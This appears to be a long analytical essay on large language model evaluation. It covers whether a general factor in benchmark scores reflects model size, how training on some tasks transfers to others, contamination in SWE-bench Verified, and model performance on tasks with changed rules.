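A general factor can appear even when no two tests draw on the same ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated skills, and each benchmark tests a few hundred that no other benchmark tests. A model that has learned 30% of the skills will score about 30% on every benchmark, and one that has learned 80% will score about 80%. Across many such models, the correlations between benchmark scores would be close to 1.

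Language models fit this description well. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of web text, and a model that has learned from more of this text will have learned from more history, law and code. Kilov's machine made of millions of narrow skills would also show a strong general factor in a factor analysis, so we can't use that factor to distinguish it from a machine that uses a few ideas for everything.

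Scores may also correlate because models improve over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations whatever the reason for the progress. In Krakauer's data, the share of variation in scores explained by release date alone ranged from 47% on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond. Krakauer fitted a straight-line time trend to each benchmark and analyzed the models' deviations from it. The average correlation among these deviations was 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor but not most of it, at least if a straight line describes the progress well enough.

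Some of what remains could come from developers' choices. They know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at and train their models to do well on them. A company with more money and staff can do this for maths, code and science at once. Its models would then score above the trend on all three, even if the work on each had no effect on the others. Krakauer mentions this feedback between benchmarks and developers, but none of these studies measured it.

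### Whether the general factor is really model size

Model size is the easiest rival explanation to test, because many developers publish parameter counts. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of model size correlated 0.70 with comprehension and about 0.5 with each of the other two factors. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their general factor, with the steepest gains below 10 billion parameters.

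In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Across 4,395 openly available models, the average correlation between scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average was still 0.48, so parameter count explains only part of the correlation. The rest could reflect the amount and quality of training text, which the analysis did not include.

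Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which combines a latent factor model with a scaling law. The scaling law describes how a language model's size affects its hidden capabilities, and the latent factor model describes how those capabilities determine its benchmark scores, apart from an error specific to each task. Scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, whose bottom is set at the score expected from guessing.

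In the first of two experiments, Kearns compared the structured capabilities model with an ordinary latent factor model, which ignores model size and assumes a straight-line relationship. The ordinary model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that taking size into account shows the general factor to be an illusion.

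Kearns's own results undermine this conclusion. Kearns also tested a version with the S-shaped relationship but without size, and its largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was included. So the dominant factor split into several because Kearns changed the scale of the scores. The S-shaped version stretches differences near the top and bottom of a test. On a test where guessing earns nothing, going from 95% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 84%. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump in ability, and here a similar choice determines whether there seems to be one dominant ability or several.

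Adding size did improve the model's results on two measures that balance fit against complexity, though fit alone became slightly worse. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, so splitting one factor into three doesn't rule out a broader ability behind them. Theories of human intelligence often have this structure, with g at the top and narrower abilities below it.

In the second experiment, Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict scores on the missing task. Kearns fitted the prediction rule to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and tested it on the highest 20%. The table gives the average squared error on that 20%, measured on the stretched scale.

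| Basis for the prediction | Average error on the missing task |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Number of parameters only | 3.56 |

The structured capabilities model had a lower error than the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of its average advantage came from a single task, which asks when someone could have gone somewhere given their schedule. Kearns describes the model as generalising better, but these results don't establish that.

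Both methods predicted scores more accurately than parameter count did on all 19 tasks. A model's scores on other tasks therefore contain useful information that its size does not. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the general factor is just model size.

### Predictions that a general factor supports

A general factor can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows its cause. If a model does better than other models on nine of the benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues used, it will probably do better on the tenth, and on a new benchmark of the same kind, such as another set of difficult science questions. This prediction would be just as sound if the scores came from Thomson's unrelated skills rather than a common ability, provided the new test sampled skills in the same way.

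The same correlations make a long list of high scores less impressive. Haznitrama and colleagues point out that many current benchmarks measure largely the same thing. Ten good results on such benchmarks are therefore much weaker evidence that a model can cope with something new than ten independent results would be.

Kearns's second experiment was also an easier test than predicting performance on an unfamiliar task. The prediction rule was fitted to thousands of other models' scores on the missing task, and all 19 tasks were multiple-choice questions from one collection. No such scores exist for a task that no model has tried. The general factor also describes how models compare with one another, so it could correctly predict that one model will score higher than another on a new task even if both fail at it.

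Predictions are less certain when the new task is unlike those in the battery. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a version of Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which the test-taker works out the rules behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing shape from eight options. People average about 81%, while Qwen3-VL-235B scored about 49% and GPT-5 about 28%. Across the models, scores on the puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

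With at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to about 0.7, so this result doesn't show that the general factor and puzzle scores are unrelated. Some models also described shapes that weren't there, so part of the difficulty was in reading the images. Still, it would not have been safe to use the general factor to predict which of these models would do best on the puzzles, even though people's scores on Raven's matrices are among the better indicators of g.

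## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Researchers test whether learning one task helps a model with another by training the model further on some tasks, then comparing it with the original on tasks they left out. They call a gain on the left-out tasks transfer and a loss forgetting, although a model that scores worse may still have the ability and no longer use it. Correlated scores can't replace this controlled experiment, because a general factor can arise even from unrelated skills.

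### Leaving out whole types of task

Two teams ran large experiments of this kind in 2021, using instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 data sets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension. To test one type, they tuned a copy of LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, on other clusters only. For example, the copy tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) was tuned on no inference tasks, and on no paraphrasing tasks either, because the two are similar. They named the tuned model FLAN.

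FLAN did better than the untuned model on most of the withheld tasks, and the gains grew as the team added clusters to the training. Versions tuned on the same data without written instructions did much worse, so the instructions mattered. But FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence. A model trained to continue text can already attempt these tasks without instructions. This suggests that much of FLAN's gain elsewhere came from recognising which task to do, and less from becoming better at the task itself.

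Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, withheld four types of task when training a single 11-billion-parameter model, T0: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 beat the same model without the multitask training on every withheld data set, and matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, on 9 of 11. On one of the two exceptions, a sentence-completion test, T0's typical accuracy rose from 34% to 58% when the team removed the instructions from the test's prompts.

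Size mattered much more for FLAN, the source of the early 68-billion-parameter threshold for instruction tuning. At 8 billion parameters and below, tuning lowered scores on tasks left out of training. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Similar training helped even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0, which is evidence against this as a general rule. Webson and colleagues note that T0 started from a model that had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue text, and that its prompts varied more in length and style. Neither team tested which difference was responsible.

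Both teams withheld tasks from tuning but not from pre-training. They found no sign that test questions in the pre-training text explained their results, but the text could still contain similar questions. Webson and colleagues mention websites that list trivia questions with answers.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared training methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which it had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The team also trained the model to find its way through streets using compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right". The table gives scores under the changed rules, with navigation scored step by step.

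| Task under changed rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, from images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The difference between the methods is clear, but "generalizes" overstates the result on the card game, where the better model still failed 85% of the time. The fine-tuned model probably scored 1.3% on navigation because it kept giving compass directions, not because it had lost the ability to navigate. Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to teach the model the required output format.

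Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at maths had not improved at other tasks, and the exceptions had mostly been trained with reinforcement learning. The team then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems using two methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, and reinforcement learning, in which it got a reward for a correct final answer. Both methods roughly doubled its average maths score. On a coding test, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 29.7% to 40.6%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, accuracy barely changed after reinforcement learning but fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

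They summarised transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on maths).

The reinforcement-learning model scored about 80 on an index of relative gains across other reasoning tasks. Most of that score comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%, and relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low starting point. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15. A later team measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench, so much of the gain may reflect differences in how the teams prompted or marked the base model.

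The evidence that imitation transfers poorly also depends on when training stops. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 maths solutions with long chains of thought. After one pass through the data, they saw the weak transfer that Huan's team had reported. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. Scores on several tests outside maths fell at first, which would have looked like forgetting if training had stopped early, but they then recovered and passed the starting level.

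This recovery needed good solutions and a capable model. Training on lower-quality maths solutions cut the coding score to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little or got worse, producing longer answers without better reasoning. Even the successful models became more likely to fulfil harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the purpose was educational. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that long fine-tuning may be a mistake before reinforcement learning. Transfer therefore depends on more than whether a model is trained by reinforcement learning or imitation.

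### The same maths problems in two models

Reinforcement learning doesn't transfer consistently either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems from Huan's project. Training ran for 200 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The team then tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside maths. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

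| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| CodeContests (competition programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
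| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.8% → 29.1% | 61.2% → 60.2% |

On 8 of the 14 outside benchmarks, one model's score rose and the other's fell. In two of these cases the changes were less than a percentage point, but they were larger on planning, tool use and science. The training data alone would not have been enough to predict which scores would rise.

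The two models came from different families, and only Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to present an answer. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. This looks more like the result of a base model learning to stop after its answer than of learning algebra. Gemma also gained less than five points on each of the four maths tests, and nothing on one of them, so its training may not have taught it much that could transfer.

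Results differ between teams even for the same model. Huan's team reported that maths training raised Qwen's score on HaluEval by five points and left its IFEval score almost unchanged. Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model on problems from the same collection, and its scores on both tests fell by about seven points. Their model also improved less at maths, so the two runs were not equivalent.

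Two of Qwen's answers show how different cases of forgetting can be. In one, the task was to call a tool that returns facts about axolotls. The base model made a single correct call. The trained model made the same call but failed because it then generated the rest of the exchange and repeated the request. In the other, the model had to judge a claim that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, given a text that dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. The base model correctly rejected the claim, but the trained model judged it wrongly.

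Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger Qwen model hurt performance more. Gemma got worse on all 14 outside benchmarks and Qwen on 10. Some scores fell to exactly zero, including on HaluEval, where the only valid answers are yes and no. Guessing would have gotten some of these right, so many of the answers were probably unusable. The team also stopped training after one and a half passes through the data, close to the point where Ren's team saw outside scores dip before recovering.

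### Accuracy and coverage

A higher score could mean that a model solves more problems or that it solves the same ones more often. Researchers separate these by letting it attempt each problem many times. Pass@1 is ordinary one-attempt accuracy. Pass@N, or coverage, is the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success is

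1 − (1 − p)^N.

A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries has about a 10% chance of counting as covered after 1,024 attempts. For a problem it solves once in 1,000 tries, the chance is 64%. Coverage at large N therefore depends mostly on problems that the model almost never solves, which hardly affect Pass@1.

Cheng and colleagues collected 1,024 answers to each problem, before and after maths training.

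| Benchmark | Qwen, Pass@1 | Qwen, Pass@1024 | Gemma, Pass@1 | Gemma, Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
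| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

On most of the maths tests, accuracy rose while coverage fell slightly, much as in Verma's small experiments. But the AIME results are too weak to show that ability shrank. Each AIME test has 30 problems, and Qwen's coverage fell by two problems in 2024 and rose by two in 2025. Three of those four changes depend on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The team's significance test gives p = 0.5 for each year, so chance could easily explain both results. The team also reports Pass@1024 for GPQA Diamond, but this score is uninformative because a model that guesses among four options 1,024 times will hit the right one on every question.

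The clearest gain in coverage, the share of puzzles a model solves at least once, came on BoxNet, a puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection. The base models rarely solved it, and neither was trained on it. Maths training raised Qwen's coverage from 34% to 51%, and a version also trained on 5,000 coding problems reached 67%. Gemma's coverage nearly doubled, although its accuracy across all attempts fell.

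The added coding problems had a mixed effect on coding itself. On CodeContests, they raised Qwen's accuracy to 31.6% but reduced the number of problems it solved at least once from 238 to 228, out of 377. One problem it no longer solved was to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model got it right in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training, every attempt timed out. Bad luck doesn't plausibly explain this failure, because a model with the original success rate would essentially never fail 1,024 times in a row.

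### How training could reweight strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing an answer into two stages. The model first picks a strategy, such as sorting a list or comparing every pair, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on one set of problems makes the model more likely to pick the strategies that work on that set. This preference carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way, whether or not the strategies work on them.

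In the simplest version of their theory, training removes every strategy except the favoured ones, and those keep their original proportions. If the model carries out each strategy as well as before, and a suitable strategy always succeeds, the chance of solving a new problem is

success after training = P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured),

where both probabilities come from the base model.

Suppose the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B. A and B had a combined probability of 0.8, so A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, while C falls to 0.

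| Only strategy that solves the new task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 |

The same training therefore produces transfer to one task and forgetting on another, without teaching the model any new strategy. It can also raise accuracy while lowering coverage, the share of problems the model can ever solve. On a benchmark of ten problems, nine of which need A and one of which needs C, average accuracy rises from 47% to about 56%, but coverage falls from 100% to 90%. In a real training run, C would probably become rare instead of impossible, and enough attempts might still find it.

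Models with different initial preferences would get different results from the same training, which could be why Qwen and Gemma diverged. The theory would also explain why imitation causes more forgetting. Rewarding correct answers favours every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas imitation favours only those in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations used only A, the model would lose B as well.

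To look for such shifts, the team had a language model sort answers to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 answers per question from each version of Qwen. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 44% of the time.

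The theory is plausible, but it explains results better than it predicts them. It assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it isn't evidence that training never adds one. To predict transfer, a researcher would have to know which strategies a new task needs and how similarly the model processes it and the training problems, but the team measured neither in advance. Some of the forgetting, such as the wrong judgement about the magazines, is also hard to describe as a change of strategy.

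Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside exploration, this training mainly reweights answers the model could already produce. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The paper counts the gains as new capacity on problems the base model couldn't reach at all. That claim is too strong, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Whether an ability is strictly new may matter little to users, though. If training makes a method work once in three attempts instead of once in 10,000, a method that was useless before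 becomes usable.

### Transfer to related benchmarks

Gains often spread between maths, science and programming. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition maths, with a program checking its answers, and another on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring its replies. Scores on the MATH500 maths test rose from 71.6% to 79.8% for the maths copy and to 79.2% for the chat copy. On a programming test, both rose from 58.5% to about 82%.

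If chat practice helps with maths almost as much as maths practice does, most of the gain can't come from rehearsing competition problems. Tidier formatting also explains little of it. By the team's count, reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were under 2% even before training. Training may have made the model more consistent in using a careful way of working it already had. Transfer was weaker from maths to chat. On a test of conversation, the chat-trained copy's win rate reached 61%, compared with 30% for the maths-trained copy.

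Training on more specialised problems can have similar effects. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples. The model's accuracy on GSM8K maths word problems rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning, but was 82% after imitation alone.

Even training on puzzles with made-up words can help. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logic problems for another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each problem gives facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and the model has to pick which of four statements follows. Many of the terms are invented, so the model has to work from the rules. The team could set the kinds of rule a proof uses and what they call its depth, the number of steps in its longest chain.

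After training on the richest logic, with "and", "or", "not" and "for all", the model's average over eight ordinary benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1%. With only "if-then" rules, or with "and" added, the average levelled off at around 52%. The difference remained between versions trained for about the same number of steps, so richer problems helped more than extra practice on simple ones. Training by imitation did not produce these gains, and neither did rewards that did not depend on whether an answer was correct.

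But the "ordinary benchmarks" were six maths tests and two sets of mostly scientific questions. Like the programming tests in the other studies, these are self-contained problems whose answers a program can check, and pre-training text contains many similar problems. A gain on them is real transfer, but it is weak evidence that the training would help with unfamiliar kinds of task.

### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

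Wang and colleagues also used the logic problems to test how far a skill extends beyond its training range. They trained models on proofs up to a given depth, then tested them on deeper proofs with the same rules and kind of question. Models trained on deeper proofs could handle deeper tests, but their range was still limited. At about three times the trained depth, the accuracy of the two models with the deepest training, at depths of 12 and 14, approached the 25% expected from guessing.

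Accumulated small errors don't easily explain a fall to chance at three times the trained depth. If a model is right 90% of the time at its trained depth, and tripling the depth gives it three times as many chances to go wrong, it should still be right about 73% of the time (0.9³). Someone who had fully learned the rules would take longer on a deeper proof but wouldn't have to guess. The fall to chance therefore suggests that the model's method breaks down, unless the amount of work grows much faster than the depth.

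Developers can extend the range by training on deeper proofs, but this takes more training steps. The number of steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for simple "if-then" rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training in the first case and six times as much in the second. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the limit comes from the training rather than the network's design. That is reasonable for the depths they tested, but developers still can't count on the model to handle a new range without training on it.

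Besides differing in depth, an unfamiliar task may give a model different tools or change the effects of its actions. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents trained under one fixed set of rules remain prone to failure when the rules change, and that developers should train them under many different sets. The card-game results and FLAN's gains from extra task clusters are consistent with this argument.

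*EnvFactory* (2026) trained Qwen models to use tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments. Scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose with each increase in the number of environments. The second increase helped less than the first, which the paper attributes to overlap between environments, but it also added only 10 environments instead of 25. The unseen tasks, like the training tasks, consisted of calls to software functions, so the experiment shows transfer to new tools but didn't test transfer to other kinds of work.

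## What counts as a new task, and how models do on new ones

A task can be new to a model in several ways, and a model that handles one kind of novelty may fail at another. The table shows five kinds, using two-digit addition as the example.

| What is new | Example | What the model needs besides ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | 47 + 38, if this sum never appeared in training | Nothing, if it learned a method and not a list of answers |
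| Wording | A jar holds 47 coins and someone drops in 38 more. How many are there now? | To recognise the question as addition |
| Subject matter | The total of two doses in a nurse's abbreviated notes | To find the numbers in an unfamiliar kind of text |
| Combination of known skills | 47 + 38, with the answer in Roman numerals | To feed the result of one skill into another |
| Rule | 47 + 38 in base 9 | To change one step of the method and keep the rest |

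In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus eight is one nine and six, so the last digit is 6 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 86. A model that adds in base 10 as usual will answer 85.

The table's order is only approximate, since an obscure medical note may give a model more trouble than a small change of rule. Novelty is also different from difficulty. Base-9 addition is easy despite being unusual, and multiplying two 30-digit numbers is hard even though the rule is familiar.

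### Change of domain and change of task

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as the true function from inputs to outputs, which a model tries to learn. New wording or subject matter changes the inputs but not this function, so it is a change of domain. Switching addition from base 10 to base 9 changes the task, because 47 + 38 then has a different correct answer. Switching to Roman numerals also changes the task, but the new function combines two old ones.

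A model that fails after a change of domain may never have learned the function properly. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a program that recognises cars may rely on the road in the background and so fail when shown a car indoors. After a change of task, a model may instead fail because it can't adapt a function it learned perfectly.

In practice, one change often brings the other. People define the task, and a hospital may use a word such as "event" differently from a newspaper, so moving a model from news to medical notes may change the function as well as the text.

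### Why novelty is hard to certify

To be sure that a task is new to a model, researchers would have to search everything the model was trained on. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish this text. Even with access, a search for exact matches would miss a lot of test material. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how such material gets into training, including through paraphrased questions and data sets derived from a benchmark. Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on it, by repeatedly checking the score and keeping the changes that raise it.

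Researchers therefore estimate novelty from indirect evidence. For programming languages, they can count public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 projects labeled Python, 2,028 labeled Brainfuck and 11 for a language called Shakespeare. A model has probably seen very little Shakespeare code, but nobody outside the company that trained it can say that it has seen none.

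### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the original fix, writes its own fix, and passes if hidden tests succeed. The original fixes are public.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details, and another model checked that it hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. Each of the three models reproduced the original repair or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini reproduced details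 of one task, including the line numbers of the repair, when given little more than the task's identification number. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Another part of the audit gives a rough idea. Experienced engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as the exact name of a function. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought included the fact that a later version of the software had a parameter with the required name. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, although the model may have guessed some of the missing details.

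The faults also lowered scores. They affected about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that had not memorized the repairs might not score far above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

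The figures in this second audit imply that models passed some broken tasks. One of its two reviews found 200 broken tasks, and a model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. About 30 of the 200 had tests too lax to catch an incomplete repair. To pass any of the others, the model must have met requirements that the description left out or got wrong. The score doesn't show whether it inferred those requirements from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or remembered them.

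### Training on the test task

A model can also be well prepared for a test without having seen any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". For example, a developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the pre-training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to athletes training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

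To measure its effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is pre-training computation and r is the score expected from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices, and 0 for older ones. The constant θ is therefore the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computation.

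The newer models' advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both tests.

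They also used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, to check whether the newer models had simply memorised questions. Researchers usually score these tests by answer probabilities, without listing the options in the prompt, and scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models scored 11 to 12 points higher. The newer models were better at picking from a list, and memorised questions can't easily explain this because the questions were the same in both versions.

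Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. After practice on 64,000 questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10^20, about 23 times fewer. In the Pythia family, that is roughly the difference between a model with 6.9 billion parameters and one with 410 million. Practice also made scores more predictable. A straight line on the logarithm of computation explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Using the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove other jumps, did not remove the jump on MMLU. Much of the apparent emergence on MMLU was therefore due to a lack of practice with the format, as Zhao and colleagues also suspected.

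The correction makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't be used to predict how a model will do on a new task, because it measures performance after practice and a new task has no practice material. It could also hide a real difference between models. If a newer model managed a task unprepared because its abilities were broader, practice might bring the older models level, and the newer model's advantage would be wrongly put down to preparation.

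### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can also change a task so that the memorised answer is wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks. They changed one assumption in each, kept the general method the same and explained the change in the prompt. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule |
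|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% in base 10 | 38.6% in base 9 |
| Working out what a Python program returns | 73.5% | 24.8% if lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 |
| Placing three objects by compass direction | 98.0% | 9.0% if the directions are turned by 180 degrees |
| Judging whether four opening chess moves are legal | 87.8% | 53.6% if knights and bishops swap places (guessing gives 50%) |
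| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | 98.8% | 82.7% if the premises contradict common sense |

To check whether GPT-4 had misunderstood the new rules, the team also asked simple control questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding explains only part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4 also did better in the more familiar bases that programmers use, scoring 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, compared with 56.5% in base 11. This pattern fits the context-directed extrapolation account, in which a model relies on regularities from its training data.

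Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap, raising GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and to 99.9% in base 8. This recovery is at least as informative as the remaining gap, which Wu and colleagues emphasise. GPT-4 could carry out most of the changed procedure, but often failed when it had only a description of the rule. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones, so ordinary scores carried some information about performance on the unfamiliar versions.

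The answers were easy to check, and the percentages count every failure. Each addition percentage is based on 1,000 sums. The comparison with people is weaker, because the team only hypothesizes that a person with enough time could adapt to most of these changes.

### Reasoning models and unfamiliar rules

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is far weaker than current reasoning models, whose long chains of thought should help them keep to a changed rule. In a small test in *CTE-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Flash had to predict how software would behave after a change to its code. It got 20 of the 37 affected steps right (54.1%) with reasoning switched off and 29 (78.4%) with it on. *CTE-Bench* treats the comparison as preliminary.

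Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this flexibility. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning on questions that state a rule contrary to fact. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The models often answered from facts they had learned instead of applying the rule in the question. Larger models may do this less.

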